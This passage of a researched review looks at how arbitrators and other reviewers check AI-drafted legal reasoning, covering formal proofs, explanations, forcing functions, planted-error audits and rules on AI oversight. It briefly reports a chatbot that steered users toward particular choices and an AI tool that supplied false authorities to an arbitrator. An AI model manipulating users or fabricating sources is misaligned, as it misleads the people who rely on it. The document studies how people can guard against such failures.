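| Jurisdiction | Whether the parties waited the 60 days their contract requires before arbitration | Whether they negotiated in good faith during that time |

A program is much less useful for deciding whether an email waived a deadline, a witness is credible or a delay was reasonable. Heydari and Leowald argue that it can still help with such questions. They propose a system in which a language model translates law into a formal language and a small, separate program checks the result. They promise proof that answers on matters such as deadlines and tax follow from the formalized rules, but for vaguer questions they promise only that the analysis covers every required point in the right order.

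One example is the American test for whether an activity affects commerce between states enough for Congress to regulate it. The language model has to mark each of five factors as supporting, opposing or neutral, and give a reason. The checker rejects an analysis that skips a factor, but it cannot determine whether growing a plant at home is an economic activity. A similar checklist for waiver could stop a draft award from omitting a required element, which readers of prose often miss, but only if somebody had put that element on the list.

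Sceptics reply that most disputes turn on vague terms. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule against vehicles in a park, which clearly covers cars but may or may not cover a toy car. Heydari and Leowald answer that precedent gradually settles such terms. Once a court has banned mopeds because their speed endangers pedestrians, it has to ban an equally dangerous scooter. But someone must still judge whether the scooter is equally dangerous, and higher courts can reopen a settled point. One of their footnotes describes a case in which an appeals court treated precedent as having settled that a dredge was not a vessel, and the Supreme Court reversed. Precedent also settles less in arbitration, where awards are often confidential and generally do not bind later tribunals.

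The two sides also disagree about the risk of mistranslation. Heydari and Leowald concede that their checker would confirm a conclusion drawn from the wrong rule, but they maintain that the risk is "strictly smaller" than with ordinary AI, which can misread the law and also miscalculate or invent things. That is plausible for deadlines but doubtful for questions of classification, because translation can introduce new errors. In the tax experiment, the models did worse on yes-or-no questions when they had to translate the case.

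The proposed safeguards include worked examples from legal commentary, automatically generated tests, and code that lawyers can read alongside the statute. Worked examples are especially important because general checks can miss errors. For deadlines, Heydari and Leowald suggest proving that the final date never falls before the triggering event or before the date as first calculated. A formalization that allowed 100 days instead of 90 would pass both checks, but a single worked example could reveal the error.

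Heydari and Leowald have not tested their design against ordinary legal AI, but they cite a practical success for Catala, the programming language for statutes that they build on. Researchers who used it to formalize the French rules on family benefits found an error in the official software that calculated payments. Those rules had fixed conditions and amounts, and the government had already written them into a program, so the researchers could compare their version with the official one.

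Discretion limits what a formal proof can establish, even when every term is clear. If the warehouse contract let the arbitrator excuse the owner's late notice whenever she thought it fair, a program could confirm that she had that power. But the rule would allow her either to excuse the notice or to refuse, so no proof could establish which she should choose.

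## How readers divide attention between proof, prose and evidence

An arbitrator deciding the warehouse dispute might see five things: the conclusion that the 90-day clause bars the claim, a "verified" mark, the formal derivation, a prose summary, and links to the contract, the site log and the engineer's report. She can see the mark at a glance and read the summary in under a minute. She needs much longer to check whether the system gave "aware" a defensible meaning, because she has to compare the derivation's premises with the documents. No published experiment seems to have tracked how lawyers divide their time between all five, but studies of other readers suggest what she might skip.

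### Checking formal notation

Researchers often defend logical rules by saying that people can read and check them, unlike the inner workings of a neural network. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen and when. None had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

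They then ran an experiment with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods. Participants saw a board for a game of capture the flag and a set of rules that limited how the blue team could move. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could obey the rules. Each participant judged 30 cases and got 13.6 right on average, or 45%. Random guessing would have given 33%.

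Participants were usually right about rules that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many of them stopped once they found one winning plan. An arbitrator might likewise try a formalized notice clause on the facts in front of her, get a sensible answer, and never ask which exceptions the rule leaves out. Her task is easier in one respect, because the rule only has to be right for this dispute. A solver could have done much of the participants' work by searching for a losing plan.

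Unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty. In some cases the rules were written out in indented English, and participants preferred this format, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy. People who knew formal methods tended to score higher. However, the 13 most familiar with the subject were about as confident when wrong as when right, so an arbitrator who asked such an expert to check a formalization could not use the expert's confidence to judge whether the answer was correct. Siu and colleagues also cite a study of students taking a formal specification course, who recognized symbols correctly 89% of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time.

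Explaining the output may help more than translating the notation. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) reports on a study of automotive engineers at Bosch. Some of them use model checkers, programs that test a design against its requirements. When a design fails, the model checker prints a counterexample, a sequence of states that ends in the violation. The researchers' tool turns this into a short statement naming the faulty component and the broken requirement, and it highlights the relevant states.

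In a survey of 41 engineers, a safety engineer who claimed expert knowledge said of logical formulas, "Often you just think you understood correctly what they mean". In a separate test, 13 engineers familiar with formal methods worked with the raw output and then with the explained version. Most found the explanation easier and quicker to understand. There was no control group, so practice may account for part of the improvement, and the comparison relies on the engineers' own opinions. The tool also explains only failures, so it would help an arbitrator see why a proof failed but not find a wrong premise in one that succeeded.

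### What later work adds

One experiment comes closer to comparing prose with formal reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 university students check ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error. Each student saw the solutions in one of four formats.

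| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Prose in separate, highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Code-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

All three interactive formats did better than ordinary prose, but they did not differ significantly from one another. Code-like steps did barely better than prose divided into colour-coded steps, so the layout seems to have helped more than the code.

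The first column of figures is hard to interpret, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. Each student had only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a format makes people reject correct reasoning. Finding the wrong step is better evidence of understanding. But some of the planted errors were miscalculations, which a solver would catch without human help, and the code-like steps were not machine-checked proofs.

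Another approach avoids showing people the notation. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a system that shows the user examples of behaviour and asks whether each is acceptable. Each answer eliminates every candidate formula that conflicts with it. Siu and colleagues also recommended showing example cases beside a formula. In the warehouse dispute, a system could ask whether notice on a Monday would be in time if the 90th day was a Sunday, and the arbitrator's answer would expose a formalization that left out the weekend rule. But the user must already know what the rule should do. The parties disagree about that, and examples can't settle whether the foreman's note made the owner "aware".

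### Evidence beside a written explanation

If few lawyers can check the derivation, most will have to rely on the summary and the documents. The fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues measured how a written explanation affects the use of evidence. Each of the 208 participants assessed eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate the energy it took to build. For each claim, they saw an AI system's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents they could click to open. Some also got written reasons for the verdict, and others got reasons for the system's uncertainty. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or "do more research". The AI was wrong about half the claims.

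| Written explanation | Opened all the evidence | Said they used the evidence | Used right advice | Used wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 68% | 73% | 36% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 57% | 71% | 76% | 39% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 55% | 65% | 71% | 32% |

Participants named the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else on the screen. Those given a written explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence, but about as likely to say they had used it. Perhaps they counted the passages that the explanation quoted, or felt that one document was enough. An arbitrator who had read mainly the system's extracts could similarly say in good faith that she had relied on the record.

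Less reading did not lead to significantly more over-reliance. The explanations quoted the evidence and described how each passage bore on the verdict, so readers could often spot a mismatch without opening every document. It was also easy to be cautious, because participants who doubted the AI could ask for more research without having to work out the right answer. The documents were short, too. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that people may be worse at noticing selective quotation when documents are longer or more complex, as they usually are in an arbitration file.

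A later account of the same study, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds that when people used the evidence, they relied less on the AI's advice and felt more confident in their decisions. The evidence may have exposed the AI's errors. But people who distrusted the system tended to use the evidence more, and they might have rejected more of its advice anyway.

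### How often people open sources

Warren and colleagues put the documents one click away in the same window. Many products provide only links, and people open those much less often. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions whose answers most would not know. An AI system answered each question, with or without a paragraph of explanation and three links to real sources. Half of its answers were wrong. When links were available, participants clicked at least one in 22–28% of cases, and 189 of the 308 never clicked any.

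| What came with the answer | Right in the end when the AI was right | Right in the end when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Sources helped with both right and wrong answers. Adding an explanation to the sources gained 6.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lost 8.7 when it was wrong. If people kept responding the same way, adding the explanation would help overall once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. A good legal research tool should pass that threshold easily, so removing explanations to prevent over-reliance could do more harm than good by causing under-reliance.

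When the AI was wrong, people who clicked a link ended up right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click. The links mostly led to accurate and relevant information, so opening a source does not guarantee that the reader finds or accepts the correction. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, in which case the difference overstates the benefit of clicking.

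The 22–28% figure is probably a poor estimate for arbitrators, who have a professional duty to check and much more at stake. The figure also depends on whether anyone is watching. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, participants thought aloud in front of a researcher and opened sources about 64% of the time. A law firm that tests a new tool by watching its lawyers use it may therefore see much more checking than will happen when no one is watching.

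### Agreement with the reader's first view

People also read an explanation less carefully when they already agree with its conclusion. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analyzed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would finish their degrees or drop out. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion (with an explanation in most groups), and then made a final choice. They took about half as long over the final choice when the AI agreed with their first one.

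As a test, the researchers had hidden an instruction in one explanation that told participants to choose the plainly wrong option. Of the participants who were shown it and had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. All of them had already chosen the option that the AI suggested, so they had little reason to read on. Spillner and colleagues concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well and that missing it did not mean people were careless about the task. Participants who decided in under two seconds were right more often than those who took over 20, presumably because harder cases took longer.

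This way of reading saves time, but it gives almost no protection against errors that the reader and the system share. If the arbitrator and the system both assume that the foreman's note made the owner aware, their agreement gives her a reason to skim the paragraph that would reveal the assumption. The measures of relative reliance would not record this failure, because they cover only initial disagreements.

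Disagreement with the AI led people to spend more time, but they were not very good at telling when it was right. They switched to the AI's answer in 48% of cases when it was right and in 34% when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what they would have scored by accepting every suggestion unread. When given text explanations, people with no experience of AI switched about three-quarters of the time, whether the AI was right (76.7%) or wrong (73.3%). Those with experience switched less often and were somewhat better at telling the difference, switching 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. These comparisons come from an exploratory analysis of small subgroups, so they are suggestive at best.

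### Eye-tracking evidence

Eye trackers record where a reader's gaze rests and for how long, while clicks show only which documents the reader opened. In Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues' *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), 16 hospital staff, mostly ward managers, wore eye-tracking glasses while they decided whether to accept six suggested changes to a shift plan. In one version, each suggestion came with a few words of explanation, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

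The explanations drew attention away from the plan. The median share of gaze on the plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, while the share on the suggestions and explanations rose from 18.8% to 23.7%. Participants accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions with or without explanations. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. It is equally possible that the explanations displaced useful checking. The results don't show which happened, because the study did not measure whether participants accepted good suggestions and rejected bad ones.

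*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports that doctors in a simulated intensive-care unit looked longer at unsafe AI recommendations than at safe ones and stopped more of the unsafe ones, though not all. They paid no more attention to the explanations for unsafe advice than to those for safe advice. Their medical knowledge seems to have alerted them, and they did not turn to the AI's reasons to resolve the doubt. An arbitrator who senses that a draft is wrong might likewise go straight to the contract, but she would need enough experience of such contracts to sense it.

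Fewer studies have looked at legal readers. Skylaki, Norkute and Stremitzer (2023) gave people a legal complaint with an AI-generated summary and tested the effect of highlighting parts of the text. The highlighting did not change the proportion of time readers spent on each section, though there were possible signs that it influenced how they moved through the document. In interviews for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), legal professionals described mental fatigue from long documents and said they skim the top search results for relevance. AI-generated summaries may encourage more skimming. Brown (2025), in *Do not assume that text generated by artificial intelligence is interchangeable*, reports eye-tracking experiments in which AI text was easier to skim than human writing but held attention less well.

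None of these studies tracked lawyers or judges while they checked AI-generated legal reasoning that contained known errors. Without that evidence, designers have built tools on different assumptions about what such readers need. *CourtNav* (Khadloya, Juvekar and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for judges that responds to a spoken request by opening the file at the relevant paragraph and never displays text of its own. A bad paraphrase cannot mislead a judge who uses it, but she can still miss a passage that the search does not find. *JudgmentLens* (2026) shows the AI's interpretations and links each to the original passage in the judgment. Its researchers tested it with 16 non-experts, a group that had struggled to assess the reliability of AI assistance. The evidence on whether readers open sources suggests that the links will help only if readers can follow them with almost no effort.

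### The Arbitration Legitimacy Stack

*The Arbitration Legitimacy Stack* (2026) is about what happens when a proof, a summary and the documents don't all support the same conclusion for the same reasons, although a reader who sees all three may assume that they do. It divides the legitimacy of an AI-assisted award into three layers. The rule layer identifies the rules the tribunal applied. The inference layer contains the steps from premises to conclusion, ideally in a form that a program can check. The narrative layer faithfully summarizes those steps as reasons that people can read.

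The paper argues that arbitration fails when proof, prose and evidence are disconnected. Fluent prose can hide an inference that nobody can trace, and a formal derivation can be unintelligible to the parties it binds. The paper proposes that each award include a short record of how the tribunal used AI, where the evidence came from, which steps a solver can check, and where a human overrode the system.

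A summary can misstate a valid proof. Suppose the derivation in the warehouse dispute includes the premise that a foreman's knowledge of visible damage counts as the owner's awareness. It then follows that the owner's notice came 96 days after awareness and that the clause bars the claim.

| Layer | What it contains | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The owner must give notice within 90 days of becoming aware of the loss | The contract does not define "aware" |
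| Inference | The foreman noted cracks on 1 March, so the owner was aware on 1 March | Valid, but it depends on a disputed premise |
| Narrative | "The owner knew on 1 March that the floor needed replacing" | False, because the engineer first reported this on 10 March |

The "verified" mark is accurate because it applies to the derivation. But the summary omits the parties' real disagreement. If the owner had known on 1 March that the floor needed replacing, her notice would have been late on either side's reading of "aware". An arbitrator who reads only the mark and the summary has no reason to ask whether a foreman's note is enough, so she may over-rely on the system. If she opens the engineer's report and finds that the summary is false, she may reject the conclusion altogether. That could be under-reliance, because the foreman's knowledge may well count as the owner's under the governing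 law.

Readers often miss or tolerate even an obvious mismatch. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one wrong answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with self-contradictory wrong answers like this one 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Those contradictions were within a single paragraph, and a mismatch between a summary and a derivation in logical notation would be much harder to spot.

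A system could reduce the risk by filling in a fixed template from the proof, for example "Date of awareness: 1 March. Basis: foreman's log. Assumption: the foreman's knowledge counts as the owner's". The result would read less smoothly than a paragraph from a language model, but it would show the arbitrator the disputed premise.

The framework is a proposal, and it leaves experiments on its central claim for future work. That claim is also rather strong, since parties and courts accept awards from human arbitrators, who have never supplied an inspectable record of their inferences. The layers can also agree and all be wrong. If a system misread the clause as allowing 60 days, the rule, the proof and the summary could all repeat the mistake. Someone still has to check the award against the contract, although consistency between the layers makes this easier.

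### An experiment to compare proof and prose

No published experiment appears to directly compare formal proofs with prose explanations among arbitrators or counsel. In such an experiment, participants could decide short disputes over questions such as deadlines and interest, where a panel of specialists had already agreed on the answers. For each dispute, they would all receive the source documents and a proposed conclusion. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to also receive a proof, a prose explanation, both or neither. Every participant would see some correct conclusions and two kinds of incorrect ones.

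| Group | Right conclusion | Error in translation | Error in inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Valid derivation, marked "verified" | Valid derivation from a wrong premise, marked "verified" | Derivation marked "check failed" |
| Prose | Sound argument | Argument from the same wrong premise | Argument with the same faulty step |
| Both | Derivation and argument agree | Both start from the wrong premise | "Check failed" beside a fluent argument |
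| Neither | Conclusion only | Conclusion only | Conclusion only |

A translation error might omit a clause that pauses the 90-day period during negotiations. An inference error might count 96 days as 86. A working proof checker would reject the miscount, so marking it "verified" would be unrealistic. For inference errors, the question is whether readers heed the failed check, especially when a persuasive paragraph beside it supports the conclusion.

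Researchers would record how often each group accepted correct conclusions and rejected wrong ones, whether people could identify the error, how long they took, and which documents they opened. Eye tracking on a smaller sample would show whether they read the derivation or only the mark. Another group could see the "verified" mark without the derivation. If its members made the same decisions as the proof group, the derivation would not have affected the proof group's decisions.

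The results for translation errors would be the most informative, because software already catches faulty inferences. They would favour proof if its readers rejected more translation errors than prose readers did and accepted correct conclusions at least as often, which could happen if a derivation made its premises easier to find. The opposite result would favour prose, and the system could then run the proof in the background and alert the reader only when a check failed. If readers given both did better than readers given either alone, each form would be adding something the other lacked. If readers given both caught fewer translation errors than those given prose alone, the mark would probably be falsely reassuring them. If readers given neither did best, the explanations would be keeping people from reading the documents.

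The results are likely to be mixed, so the better form would depend on which errors a system makes. Suppose readers of proofs and readers of prose both accept 80% of correct conclusions. Readers of proofs reject 40% of translation errors and 90% of inference errors, while readers of prose reject 60% and 50%, respectively. The table shows the number of correct decisions on 100 yes-or-no issues.

| The system's conclusions | With proof | With prose |
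|---|---|---|
| 80 right, 15 translation errors, 5 inference errors | 74.5 | 75.5 |
| 80 right, 5 translation errors, 15 inference errors | 79.5 | 74.5 |

The experiment would also need some correct conclusions that the solver had failed to prove, to test whether readers take "not proved" to mean "wrong". Proofs may cause this form of under-reliance, while prose does not.

Recruitment would be the main obstacle. If each person saw two errors of each kind, researchers would need roughly 100 people in each group, or 400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the acceptance of wrong conclusions from 60% to 45%. Few institutions could persuade that many arbitrators to take part, so counsel would probably have to make up most of the sample.

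## Procedures and rules meant to keep reliance in check

Tribunals already have to review AI drafts. Researchers have tested several procedures that change when or how people see advice, mostly with lay people and simple tasks. Some of these procedures reduce over-reliance, but they may also increase under-reliance. Professional bodies and legislators have also written rules that require humans to review AI output but mostly leave the choice of procedure to the reviewer.

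### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a procedure that interrupts a quick judgment and makes a person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". One version makes people decide before they see the advice. For example, an arbitrator might write down that the warehouse owner became aware of the loss on 10 March before she reads an AI draft that gives 1 March. She will then see that the dates differ, whereas if she had read the draft first, she might never have considered the later date.

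Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing functions. They analyzed the answers of 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others were given one of the forcing functions: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

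| How people got the advice | Found the ingredient when the AI was wrong | When the AI was right (estimate) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Advice and explanation at once | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| A forcing function | 27% | 67% | 57% |

The middle column can be calculated from the other two, since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Forcing cut acceptance of the AI's wrong answers from 64% to 48%, but people without any advice still did far better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The estimates suggest that forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong but lowered it by about five points when the AI was right, which was three times as common. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, forcing would lower their overall accuracy from about 66% to 63%.

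Later tests are also mixed. In the simulated criminal cases described earlier, people who judged first were not significantly more accurate after seeing wrong advice than people who saw it from the start. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that steered them towards particular choices. Those who got no warning followed it 71.7% of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced that to 53.7%, but a version that also required a written reply did not do detectably better than no warning. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It also tested a different kind of forcing, because participants had to respond to a warning rather than record their own view first.

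Forcing functions also take effort to use. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated the systems that had them as more complex. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that people already inclined to think hard benefited most. It also quotes a researcher who expects legal professionals to tolerate more friction than consumers do. An arbitrator should need less forcing than a lay participant, because her job is to form her own view of the case.

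A written first view also supplies the initial answer that the measures of Schemmer and colleagues require, so an arbitrator could later count how often the tool's draft changed her mind for better or worse. But it is no check on anything the tool adds afterwards. The arbitrator in *ARIHQ* said he had drafted his award before asking an AI tool for authorities, and he then adopted false ones.

### Arguments on both sides instead of one recommendation

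Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that most forcing functions still explain only the machine's own answer. Miller proposes a system that presents the most likely options and, when asked, gives the evidence for and against each, without recommending any. In the warehouse dispute, it would set out the case for 1 March and the case for 10 March and leave the choice to the arbitrator, who would have no recommendation to accept uncritically.

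*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested this with 375 people in Germany. Each participant read 20 facts, such as age and education, about each of four individuals and estimated the probability that the person's income was above the median. The error score is the average squared gap between that probability and the truth (1 if the income was above the median, 0 if not). Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

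| Help from the AI | Average error score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against, shown at once | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in error score were not statistically significant, but people who received evidence took longer. Of those who had to ask for it, 63% opened both sides every time. Kornowicz also describes an experiment by Le and colleagues in which evidence for several options did improve judgments of house prices, without slowing people down. The two studies used different tasks and displayed the evidence differently. Kornowicz's participants made only four estimates each, so the scores are imprecise. Both experiments used weighted features as evidence, and these have little in common with legal arguments.

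A milder approach is for the AI to describe the case without recommending an action. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical and police help for people in a mental-health crisis. A biased algorithm's recommendations led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the algorithm gave only a descriptive flag, their decisions were as unbiased as they were without AI. Ignoring the flag was right in this experiment, so the result does not show that people would heed a flag that should change their minds.

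Arbitrators already get arguments for both sides from counsel, so an AI system that also supplied such arguments would help most where one party had weak lawyers or none, or where both parties had overlooked a point. The system could also cause under-reliance by giving a hopeless argument as much space as a good one.

### Showing uncertainty

A system could instead give each answer with an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, which would help a busy reviewer decide which answers to check. Suppose 60 of 100 draft rulings are marked as 95% likely to be right and the other 40 as 70% likely. If those figures are accurate, the first group contains about 3 errors and the second about 12. An arbitrator with time to check 40 rulings would cover about 12 of the 15 errors by checking the second group, compared with about 6 if she chose at random.

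The benefit depends on how accurate the figures are and how people use them. One group in the meal experiment saw the AI's confidence whenever it was low, but did no better than people who saw only the explanation. Written reasons for the system's uncertainty did not clearly help in the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues either. Research from 2024, cited by Williams, found that language models also estimated their own reliability on legal questions poorly. Newer models may do better, but a tribunal would need test results for the tool it uses before it skipped reviewing a ruling marked 95%.

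### Adapting explanations to trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) change what an AI system shows users according to how much they currently trust it. In their experiments, lay people answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each problem, participants made a decision, saw the AI's answer and confidence, decided again, and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

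Deciding first did not stop the doctors from over-relying. When they disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis, they switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected correct diagnoses 68% of the time when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. The adaptive system therefore gave reasons for its answer when trust was below 5 and reasons for doubt when it was above 8. The table shows the results with a real language model and science questions, for cases where the person and the AI at first disagreed.

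| | Ordinary system | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final accuracy at those moments | 58.4% | 67.8% |

This is one of the few remedies that reduced both errors. Timing seems to matter, since doctors who always got supporting reasons became less accurate. A ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A message that the AI was "thinking", meant to reassure people whose trust was low, had little effect.

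The groups were small, with 20 doctors or 30 lay people in each, and the design would be hard to transfer to arbitration. Participants learned the right answer after every problem, which arbitrators almost never do. The system also relied on participants' own reports of their trust. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, the best estimates correlated only moderately with those reports (about 0.5). They also acknowledge that high trust may be justified if the system is much better than the user at the task. On a tribunal of three, an adaptive system could show each arbitrator different reasons for the same ruling, so they would deliberate from different texts.

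### Planted errors and training on a specific tool

None of these procedures measures how many errors an institution's arbitrators miss. The institution could find out by planting errors and counting how many the arbitrators miss. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans and record whether the screeners report them.

An institution might plant 20 wrong rulings in practice files and find that reviewers catch 12, or 60%. If the same reviewers caught six genuine errors in live drafts, the drafts probably contained about ten, four of which got through. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. It also assumes that planted errors are as easy to notice as genuine ones. Williams describes a benchmark by Liu and colleagues that tested citation-checking software by inserting errors into legal briefs.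 The systems reliably found nonexistent cases and mismatched names but not misrepresented holdings. If human reviewers are similar, a test that plants only invented cases will greatly overstate their catch rate.

The practice files also need correct rulings, so that the institution can count how many of them reviewers wrongly reject. Otherwise reviewers could pass the test by rejecting everything. Experimenters often plant errors to study readers, but no published trial appears to have tested planted errors as a routine safeguard in legal work. The main drawbacks are the time experts spend writing realistic errors and the risk of leaving one in an open case. Using closed cases avoids that risk, but reviewers who know they are being tested will probably check more than usual.

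Planted errors could also be part of training. Training on a specific tool can teach a lawyer that it handles deadlines well but often misses later amendments to a contract, which is more than she would learn from a general warning that AI may be wrong. This builds the specificity of trust that Lee and See describe. The evidence that such training works is indirect. Training with JudgeGPT shifted judges towards requests whose answers were easier to verify, but nobody measured whether it helped them reject wrong answers. Shaw and Nave's participants became more discerning when they received feedback and payment, which suggests that a course should let lawyers commit to a decision on real output and then learn whether they were right. The lessons go out of date when the supplier changes the model.

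### What a spot check can find

A tribunal with little time may check a random sample of a draft's citations. Take a draft award with 40 authorities, two of them wrong, and an arbitrator who checks ten. The first wrong authority has a 30 in 40 chance of being outside her sample. If it is, 29 of the remaining 39 places are also outside, so the chance of missing both is

30/40 × 29/39 = 0.56.

She will therefore find nothing wrong more often than not, and may sign with more confidence than before she checked.

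| Authorities checked at random | Chance of missing both | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 44% |
| 20 | 24% | 76% |
| 27 | 10% | 90% |
| 31 | 5% | 95% |

Random checks work better when errors are common. If five of the 40 authorities were wrong, a random sample of ten would miss all five only about 22% of the time. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to detect a bad tool or a careless draft, provided that the arbitrator checks everything else after finding a single error.

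She could instead check every authority on which the outcome depends. Perhaps 12 of the 40 support the rulings that decide the case. If one of those 12 is wrong, she will read it, whereas a random sample of 12 from the 40 would include it only 30% of the time. At half an hour per case, either check takes six hours, while reading all 40 would take 20. The targeted check may miss errors in the other 28, but by definition those errors would not change the result. They could still embarrass the tribunal or give the loser an argument for annulment, so it makes sense to confirm quickly that all 40 exist.

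The targeted check depends on the arbitrator choosing the right 12 citations. A draft that treats the date of awareness as obvious may cite nothing for it, which leaves her no citation to check on the point that decides the case. She should identify the decisive issues from the parties' submissions before turning to the draft's citations.

Neither method can find an authority that the draft left out, even if the arbitrator checks every citation, because both select only from the 40 that the draft cites. She can look for missing authorities fairly quickly by comparing the draft's list with those in both sides' submissions. If neither party cited a missing authority, only a fresh search might find it, and she may also have to invite the parties to comment before relying on it.

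### What the rules ask of arbitrators and counsel

Arbitration bodies have issued guidelines on AI that agree on the main points. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's 2024 guidelines forbid arbitrators to delegate any part of their personal mandate to an AI tool. Arbitrators also must not assume that sources exist if the tool cannot cite ones they can verify. The same guidelines expect counsel to review AI output for factual and legal accuracy. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' 2025 guideline tells arbitrators to verify AI output independently and makes them responsible for the whole award. The American Arbitration Association's 2025 guidance asks arbitrators to keep their independent judgment and check AI output. These texts are mostly guidance that parties or tribunals can choose to adopt.

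The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) created Part 161 of the court rules, in effect since 1 June 2026. Part 161 allows lawyers and parties to use AI to prepare court filings and says courts should not make them disclose it. It also contains a model rule, which binds people only where a court adopts it. Under that rule, anyone who uses AI to prepare a filing must understand the tool's capabilities and limitations, review the filing carefully and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated material. By signing the filing, a person certifies that they did this review, and the court may sanction them if it finds that they did not.

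Part 161 covers papers filed in the state's courts, so it would apply to a petition to annul an arbitration award but not to a brief in the arbitration. The certification also addresses only fabrication, so a brief that omits the controlling case would satisfy it, although the omission might breach the lawyer's other duties.

Williams describes a separate New York policy for judges that deems general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal research and writing. An advisory committee adds that judges may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. Like the guidelines for arbitrators, this advice reserves the decision for a human but does not specify how a judge who reads a finished draft should keep her judgment independent of it.

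### The European Union's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act, which names automation bias, requires suppliers under Article 14 to design "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, and can disregard or override that output. Another article requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Awareness may not prevent over-reliance, since the students in Skitka and Mosier's flight experiment knew that the computer could be wrong and often followed it anyway.

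The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes AI systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to facts, and systems used "in a similar way" in alternative dispute resolution. Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) analyzes draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026. The guidelines expressly include arbitration, because awards have legal effects, but usually exclude mediation. A system that drafts a decision is covered even if a human makes the final one, and Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* confirms that human involvement does not change the classification. Tools that transcribe hearings, build chronologies or help counsel prepare submissions fall outside the category.

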